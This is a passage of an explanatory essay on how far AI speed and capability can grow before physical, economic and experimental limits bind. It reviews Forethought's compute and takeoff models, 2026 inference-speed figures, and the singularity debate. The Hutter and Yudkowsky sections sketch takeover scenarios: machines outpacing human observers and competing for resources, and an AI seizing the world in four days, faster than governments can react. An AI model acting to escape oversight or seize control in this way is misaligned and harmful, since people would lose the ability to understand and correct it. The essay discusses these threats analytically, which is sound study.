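Machines would run into limits that depend on how people build computers long before they came near Lloyd's limits. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), a research note from Forethought, estimates how much room is left in terms of effective compute, which counts better software as if it were extra hardware. For example, a program that needs half as many operations for the same result doubles effective compute.

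| Source of growth | Room left, as a power of ten | Equivalent doublings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Software | about 13 (range 9 to 17) | 43 |
| Chip technology | about 2 with present methods, about 6 near Landauer's limit | 7 to 20 |
| Chip production with energy captured on Earth | about 5 | 17 |
| Further chip production with all the Sun's energy | about 9 more | 30 |

The software figure starts from an estimate that a human lifetime of learning takes 10^24 operations. GPT-6 did not exist when the note appeared, so Davidson and colleagues extrapolated from the growth between GPT-2 and GPT-4 and guessed that GPT-6's training would take 10^29 operations. If each operation were as useful as one in a brain, software could improve by at least five powers of ten before it learned as efficiently as a person.

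They then added 4 to 12 more, because a brain is unlikely to be the best possible learner. People spend little of their lives on focused study, much of the material they learn from is poor, and evolution found the brain's methods by blind search. The total is 9 to 17, with a midpoint of 13.

This is the least certain of the estimates. Its low and high ends differ by a factor of 100 million. Most of the total comes from a judgement about how much better than a brain an algorithm could be, and the rest comes from an extrapolation about one model's training run and a rough figure for the brain.

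Davidson and colleagues measured the efficiency of chips in operations per joule, and present chips perform about 10^13. Epoch estimated that present methods leave room for a 200-fold improvement, or about two powers of ten. Landauer's limit allows about 3 × 10^20 bit erasures per joule. An operation that takes two 8-bit numbers and returns one loses 8 bits, which Davidson and colleagues rounded up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps. The limit is therefore 3 × 10^19 operations per joule, about six and a half powers of ten above present chips. Landauer's limit is well established, so the main uncertainty is whether engineers can get near it with conventional chips or go past it with reversible ones.

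The production estimate is based on energy. Data centres use 1 to 1.5% of the world's electricity, and AI accounts for 10 to 20% of that, so AI chips use 0.1 to 0.3% of the total. Davidson and colleagues supposed that this share could grow 100-fold. Solar power on Earth could increase the economy's energy supply about 3,000-fold. Together these give a factor of 300,000, or a little over five powers of ten. Capturing all the energy the Sun emits would multiply that by another billion.

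Altogether, the estimates allow for growth of 24 powers of ten with energy from Earth and 33 with the whole output of the Sun. Davidson and colleagues call the work a rough note, and it does not account for human constraints. They say regulation or diminishing returns could slow progress well before it reaches these limits.

### Why more computing is not faster thinking

Effective compute can grow by thirty-three powers of ten, or about 110 doublings, only because most of the growth is parallel. The same growth in serial speed alone looks like enough to pass nearly every ceiling in the first table. A machine that started at 100 steps per second would end at 10^35 steps per second, and light would travel about 3 × 10^−27 metres during each step, or two trillionths of the width of a proton.

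Chip production accounts for 14 of the 33 doublings, but extra chips add minds without speeding any of them up. More operations per joule do not guarantee faster steps either. A chip often uses less energy per operation when it runs more slowly, so designers can improve efficiency by giving up speed.

Software speeds up thinking when it reduces the number of sequential steps. If a new method reaches the same conclusion in half as many sequential steps, the machine's subjective speed-up doubles on the same hardware. A method that halves the parallel work within each step saves energy and chips, but the answer may take just as long.

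At 100 steps per second, the brain takes about 10^11 sequential steps in thirty years. If a lifetime of learning takes 10^24 operations, the brain performs about 10^13 of them in parallel at each step. An engineer could therefore cut the total number of operations by a factor of a trillion without reducing the number of sequential steps.

Reading memory causes a similar problem. Lloyd considered a computer that stores 10^23 bits, about one per atom. With a single connection carrying a trillion bits per second, reading and rewriting the whole memory would take thousands of years, no matter how fast its atoms could perform operations.

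### Serial speed in 2026

Ordinary processors run at roughly three to six billion clock cycles per second, which already matches the first ceiling in the table, because signals inside a chip usually travel much less than 10 cm in one cycle. But each cycle does very little work, and even a small language model needs billions of operations to produce one word.

A better measure for language models is the number of tokens per second in a single answer. A token is a piece of text, on average about three quarters of an English word. Models usually write one token at a time, and each depends on those before it, so writing is a serial process.

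OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (August 2026) announced a service that runs GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 750 tokens per second, 14 times its standard speed. By October, GPT-6 Astra also had an Ultrafast mode, which Harris puts at up to eight times that model's standard speed, without giving a figure in tokens. The Taalas chip is much faster but runs a much weaker model, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights. Nexithon Technologies reports 16,960 tokens per second, about 48 times as fast as Nvidia's chips.

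The comparisons below assume that people speak at 150 words a minute and read silently at 240:

| Model and service | Tokens per second | Compared with speech | Compared with reading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | about 54 | 16 times | 10 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | up to 750 | 225 times | 140 times |
| Llama 3.1 8B on the Taalas chip | 16,960 | 5,100 times | 3,200 times |

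These ratios do not measure subjective speed-up, because people do much of their thinking without words, and a model may write thousands of tokens on a problem that a person solves at a glance, or need only a few for one that takes a person a long time. Llama 3.1 8B is also far less capable than a human expert, so its 16,960 tokens are not equivalent to an expert's thinking at 5,000 times the speed.

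Llama 3.1 8B passes each token through 32 layers in sequence, because each layer needs the output of the one before. The Taalas chip completes about 540,000 of these layers per second. If one layer counts as one step, the chip is 12.4 doublings above the assumed rate of a neuron, half of the 24.8 that the 10 cm machine allows. Each layer contains several operations in sequence, so counting those instead would give more doublings.

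The main delay in producing a single answer comes from moving data. *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (Er, 2026) explains that a conventional AI chip has to fetch the model's weights from separate memory to produce each token. Cerebras, which makes the hardware for GPT-5.6 Sol's Ultrafast mode, builds chips the size of a whole silicon wafer and keeps the weights in 44 gigabytes of memory on each one. Taalas eliminates the fetching, which *AMD Buys Startup Taalas To Bake AI Models Straight Into Silicon* (Lilly, 2026) describes as a way around the limits on both memory speed and power. Both designs shorten the distance that data travel between steps, and shorter distances also allow faster computation under the physical limits.

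Generating tokens faster speeds up a whole job by a smaller factor. On a set of realistic office tasks, Cerebras found that Ultrafast mode finished 5.6 times as quickly as the standard service, although it can write up to 14 times as fast. If it wrote 14 times as fast throughout, about 12% of the original time must have gone to steps that did not speed up, such as waiting for other software. With that 12% unchanged, even a model that wrote infinitely fast would finish the tasks less than nine times as quickly as the standard service.

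## Whether forecasts of an intelligence explosion need an infinity

The ceilings on serial speed stop the doublings only after machines are thinking thousands or millions of times as fast as people. Forecasts of an intelligence explosion may therefore change very little without the infinity. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) gives the figures from a well-known model by Nick Bostrom. In the model, a machine's intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. A ceiling at a thousand times the starting level would remove only the last few days of that curve. Thorstad rejects the model because he thinks growth would slow down long before that point.

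### A rise to a distant ceiling

Chalmers sets a finite target for superintelligence, a machine at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Machines need to keep designing better successors for only a limited number of generations to reach this level, and he suggests 100 as an example. If the target is a hundredfold increase in some ability and each generation improves on the last by 10%, 49 generations are enough.

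Speed does not have to rise very far either. Suppose the machines in the four-year series stop getting faster after ten doublings, at about 1,000 times the human pace. The other 39 generations then take 17 hours each, and the last one arrives 26 days after the four-year mark. If every machine also takes a month to build, the series takes a little over eight years. With no gain in speed, it takes 98 years.

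*Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (Loosemore and Goertzel, 2011) sets the threshold for an intelligence explosion at 100 to 1,000 times the human level, and counts even a century-long climb to that level as "an explosion of sorts". If a thousandfold gain were entirely in speed, a machine could go from high-school physics to the theory of relativity in a day.

Hutter agrees that physics will probably prevent a true infinity. But he thinks present computers are so far from the physical limits that turning the whole planet into the best possible computer would come reasonably close to one. He adds that engineering difficulties could stop the process much earlier. The result might then resemble the past changes in economic growth that Hanson describes. In Hanson's account, the economy doubled every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years once farming began and every 15 years in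 the industrial era. Hanson thinks superhuman machines could shorten the doubling time to a month or even a week.

All of these scenarios need the gains to continue. Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle within the technology itself. In his example, a 10% increase in intelligence leads to a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Infinitely many such improvements would together raise intelligence by only about 21%, the same as two generations of 10% gains. Chalmers thinks a 10% gain is more likely to lead to larger ones. He also argues that a limited gain in intelligence, combined with a large gain in speed, would have some of the same effects as an explosion.

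### A model with a ceiling

Davidson and Houlden built a ceiling into their 2025 model for Forethought. The model starts when AI takes over all the research at an AI company. In place of each human researcher, the company has 30 equally capable AIs, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. The number of chips stays fixed from then on, so all further progress comes from software.

The model has four uncertain inputs. Davidson and Houlden ran it many times with values drawn at random from these ranges:

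| Input | Low | Middle | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Initial jump in the pace of software progress | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| r, the doublings of software for each doubling of total research effort | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limit, in years of AI progress at recent rates | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| p, the doublings in pace when the number of researchers doubles | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

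By their estimate, software had been doubling every three months, so an eightfold jump shortens this to about 11 days. Each later doubling takes 2^(p(1/r − 1)) times as long as the one before. A constant r above 1 would produce an infinity, so the model lowers r by the same amount at every doubling until it reaches zero at the ceiling. Progress speeds up while r is above 1, slows once r falls below 1 and stops when r reaches zero.

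Davidson and Houlden measure the outcome in years of overall AI progress at recent rates:

| Amount of progress | Chance that it takes a year or less | Chance that it takes four months or less |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least 3 years' worth | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years' worth | 18% | 12% |

They attribute half of recent progress to software and half to extra computing power, so three years' worth of overall progress equals six years' worth of software progress.

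The more likely outcome, four years' worth of overall progress in one year, hardly depends on acceleration. It would happen if the pace of software progress jumped eightfold and then held steady. With the middle values for every input, the feedback always adds less than a third to the initial pace. Ten years' worth in one year would depend more on acceleration, because software progress would have to average 20 times its recent pace.

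The distance to the limit matters most when r starts high. Software speeds up until r has fallen to 1, which happens after a fraction 1 − 1/r of the distance, where r is the starting value. The table gives the resulting improvement in powers of ten:

| Starting value of r | Limit 6 powers of ten away | Limit 11 away | Limit 16 away |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 5.5 | 8.0 |
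| 3.6 | 4.3 | 7.9 | 11.6 |

After that point, software still improves, but each doubling takes longer than the last. Davidson and Houlden say that ten years of progress in one year is possible if the limit is more than ten orders of magnitude away and r stays high until software is close to it. They think 30 years of progress in one year would require either 30 orders of magnitude of further improvement or a fundamentally new kind of AI.

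The middle value of r comes from adjusting Epoch's figure of 1.4 for image recognition. The estimate first doubles because better training methods also make systems more capable, then rises to 4 to include improvements made after the main training run. It falls to 3 because computing power for experiments would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers would no longer have ever-larger hardware to explore, and to 1.2 because returns tend to get worse over time. Some of these adjustments are little more than guesses. If the last reduction had been 0.8 instead of 0.5, r would have started below 1 and progress would have slowed from the beginning.

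This scenario doesn't require extreme speed. Davidson and Houlden cite Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that six years' worth of progress might give a company 1,000 times as many AIs, each much more capable but only four times as fast. The company could go from 30,000 AIs at the level of top experts, thinking at 30 times human speed, to 30 million superintelligent AIs thinking at 120 times human speed. If a person takes 100 steps per second, the faster machines take 12,000, which is far below any physical limit.

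Including the time needed to train new systems changes the probabilities by at most two percentage points. But in this variant, training time halves whenever the pace of progress doubles, so it does not test a fixed delay. In another variant, AI speeds up research gradually before fully automating it. The chance of ten years' progress in one year then rises from 17% to 32%, probably because Davidson and Houlden also used more favourable values for r and the distance to the limit.

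### Growth that slows early

Thorstad argues that advocates of superintelligence need strong evidence that growth will continue through many orders of magnitude, and that they have not provided it. He does not claim that superintelligence is physically impossible. Chalmers supports his optimism by comparing Alan Turing, who helped design the computer, with an average person, who would have designed nothing of importance. Thorstad objects that this is a single example from the early days of computing, when many easy discoveries remained. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing machines.

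Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish to catch go first. A billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but to fewer than one by the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, chipmakers kept Moore's law going only by increasing their research effort 18-fold. Thorstad argues that using AIs as researchers would not solve this problem, because it comes from the subject and not from the people studying it.

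The chip figures can also support the case for an explosion. While research effort doubled about four times, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, which makes r about 5. If the researchers had been software whose research capacity grew in proportion to the number of transistors, each doubling would have come sooner than the last, even though ideas were getting harder to find. Diminishing returns therefore rule out an explosion only if they are steep enough to push r below 1.

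Thorstad answers that intelligence does not grow in proportion to hardware. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but he doubts that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. He cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues covering chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration. In each field, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly.

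The computer scientist Ed Felten made a similar argument in 2018 on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. He pointed out that chess programs' Elo ratings, the standard measure of playing strength, had risen in almost a straight line for more than 30 years, although both hardware and algorithms had improved exponentially. If designing machines works the same way, a machine's rate of improvement might be proportional only to the logarithm of its intelligence. Its intelligence would then grow with time T roughly as T log T, barely faster than a straight line.

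The Elo scale is logarithmic. A player rated 100 points above an opponent should win about 64% of the time, which is odds of 16 to 9, or about 1.8. Under the standard formula, every further 100 points multiplies the odds by the same factor. A steady rise in rating is therefore an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent.

Chalmers concedes that his own argument would fail on some scales of intelligence, perhaps including a logarithmic one. Hutter gives the opposite example. Suppose perfect chess play has an intelligence of 1 and a program's intelligence I rises steadily towards it. On the scale 1/(1 − I), the program's score goes to infinity, though its last few improvements hardly change how well it plays. Felten's argument therefore depends on what happens when a more intelligent machine designs its successor, which chess ratings don't measure. He says nobody can know for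 sure, but finds diminishing returns very plausible.

Felten also rejected the idea of faster-than-exponential growth. In Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, he wrote that virtually nothing in nature or human affairs grows this way, and that he knew of no theoretical basis for expecting a literal infinity. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied in the comments that human output had grown faster than exponentially over long periods. Population growth, for example, rose from 0.001% a year to 0.01%, then 0.1%, then 1%. Christiano accepted that growth rates cannot keep rising forever, but asked whether they could still reach 10% or 100% a year, which most people would call a singularity.

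Thorstad also warns about bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of an algorithm's work can speed up and the rest cannot, the whole algorithm can run at most ten times as fast. A tenfold cap on software progress would rule out Forethought's forecast of ten years of progress in one, which needs a factor of 20, but would still allow three years of progress in one, which needs a factor of six.

Hutter thinks the case that Forethought models, an intelligence explosion on fixed computing power, is implausible even if algorithms improve. His own scenarios depend on growing computing power.

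### Inside and outside a speed explosion

Hutter concludes that a speed explosion need not feel like an intelligence explosion to the software minds inside it, because they notice no change when their whole virtual world speeds up with them. He thinks outside observers would see the machines speed up at first and then lose track of them.

He distinguishes two kinds of explosion by where the extra computing power comes from. In an inward explosion, a fixed amount of matter becomes a better and better computer. People outside could record it and study the recording in slow motion, but would fall further and further behind. Eventually their instruments would be too slow to record the details, and they could measure only broad statistical properties such as heat. In an outward explosion, the machines convert more and more matter into computers and compete with people for resources. People could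 try to flee, but the expansion might approach the speed of light.

People could lose track of what the machines are doing even if the machines' speed is finite. With a speed-up of 1,000, the machines live through 1,000 subjective days in one external day, so a recording of that day would take almost three years to play back at a human pace. Hutter points out that the machines could slow down to talk to people, but a human brain can take in only a limited amount of information. He adds that efficiently compressed data look like random noise, so a very advanced virtual society might look like noise too. That depends on what the machines choose to show, since they could also send people ordinary sentences.

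Whether people could understand a slowed-down recording of the virtual world depends on how intelligent the machines are. Hutter considers the possibility that intelligence has an upper limit and that humans are already close to it, in which case people could understand the recording. He doubts that humans are so close but cannot rule it out.

In *Hutter on Singularity*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson compares Hutter's outsiders to foragers living outside farming societies and farmers living outside industrial cities. Change was also faster inside those societies and cities. The differences in pace were finite, but they still transformed lives on both sides.

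### Fast minds in a slow world

A mind that speeds up while the world around it does not has to wait for new observations. Hutter says such a mind can think longer about each observation but gets less information per hour it experiences. It should therefore make better decisions, but there may be a limit to how much it can learn from a small amount of data.

Suppose a project needs a year of thinking and a month of waiting for experiments. With a 1,000-fold speed-up, the thinking takes about nine hours, so the project takes a little over a month instead of 13 months. An infinitely fast mind would save only another nine hours.

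Yudkowsky, who made the speed argument as a teenager, examined how much faster thinking would speed up research in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). Particle physicists wait for accelerators and astronomers for telescopes, so faster thinking alone would do little for either field. It would help pure mathematics much more, because mathematics depends almost entirely on thought. Yudkowsky noted that most laboratories close at night so that their researchers can sleep. He took this as evidence that human thinking, not equipment, limits the pace of research in most fields.

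If equipment became the main delay, investment would move towards faster equipment, but building it would still take much longer than rewriting a program. Yudkowsky thought a superintelligence might avoid this delay by learning more from existing data, and by working out how proteins fold and using them to build very small, fast machines. AI has since become very good at predicting protein structures, and no such machines have followed, though Yudkowsky had a far more capable AI in mind.

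He imagined an AI that takes over the world in four days and complains that it had to wait 20,000 subjective years for its custom-made proteins. Its thinking would have to be sped up by a factor of almost two million. The AI would have spent most of that extra thinking time waiting, yet the takeover would look terrifyingly fast from outside.

The futurist Anders Sandberg listed experiments among seven possible limits on how fast intelligence can amplify itself, along with economic growth, investment, software complexity, hardware, bandwidth and delays from the speed of light. Loosemore and Goertzel replied that some experiments may be slow only because people have not found quicker ones. A more intelligent researcher, for example, might learn the same thing from much smaller tests instead of waiting for a silicon crystal to grow. They admitted that nobody can fully know this in advance.

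In the middle case of Forethought's model, having 30 times as many researchers makes software progress 2.8 times as fast, while having researchers who think 30 times as fast makes it 5.5 times as fast. Each hundredfold increase in thinking speed makes progress ten times as fast, even though the computing power for experiments stays the same. Davidson and Houlden call this an important assumption. If each advance needs some minimum amount of experimentation, progress levels off however fast the researchers think, as in the 13-month project.

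By 2013, Yudkowsky no longer expected hardware speed to be a key factor in an intelligence explosion. He expected better algorithms to matter more, and thought an AI would spread to existing computers rather than wait for new chips. For policy, he asked when AI would start acting faster than governments, which take weeks or months to react, and faster than individuals, who take seconds or minutes. These thresholds are finite and fairly low. An AI running at 120 times human speed would have ten subjective years to think while a government deliberated for a month.

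### Evidence from 2026

The evidence on whether AI is already speeding up AI research also concerns finite gains. In November, the AI Futures Project used METR's estimate to infer that AI had made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. If half of progress normally comes from software, as Davidson and Houlden assume, and AI has sped up only that half, software is improving 2.4 times as fast as before. This is near the bottom of the 2-to-32-fold range they expect once AI takes over all the research.

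The estimate describes the current pace at one company. It does not show whether each later improvement will come sooner than the last, as both a lasting acceleration and an infinity would require.
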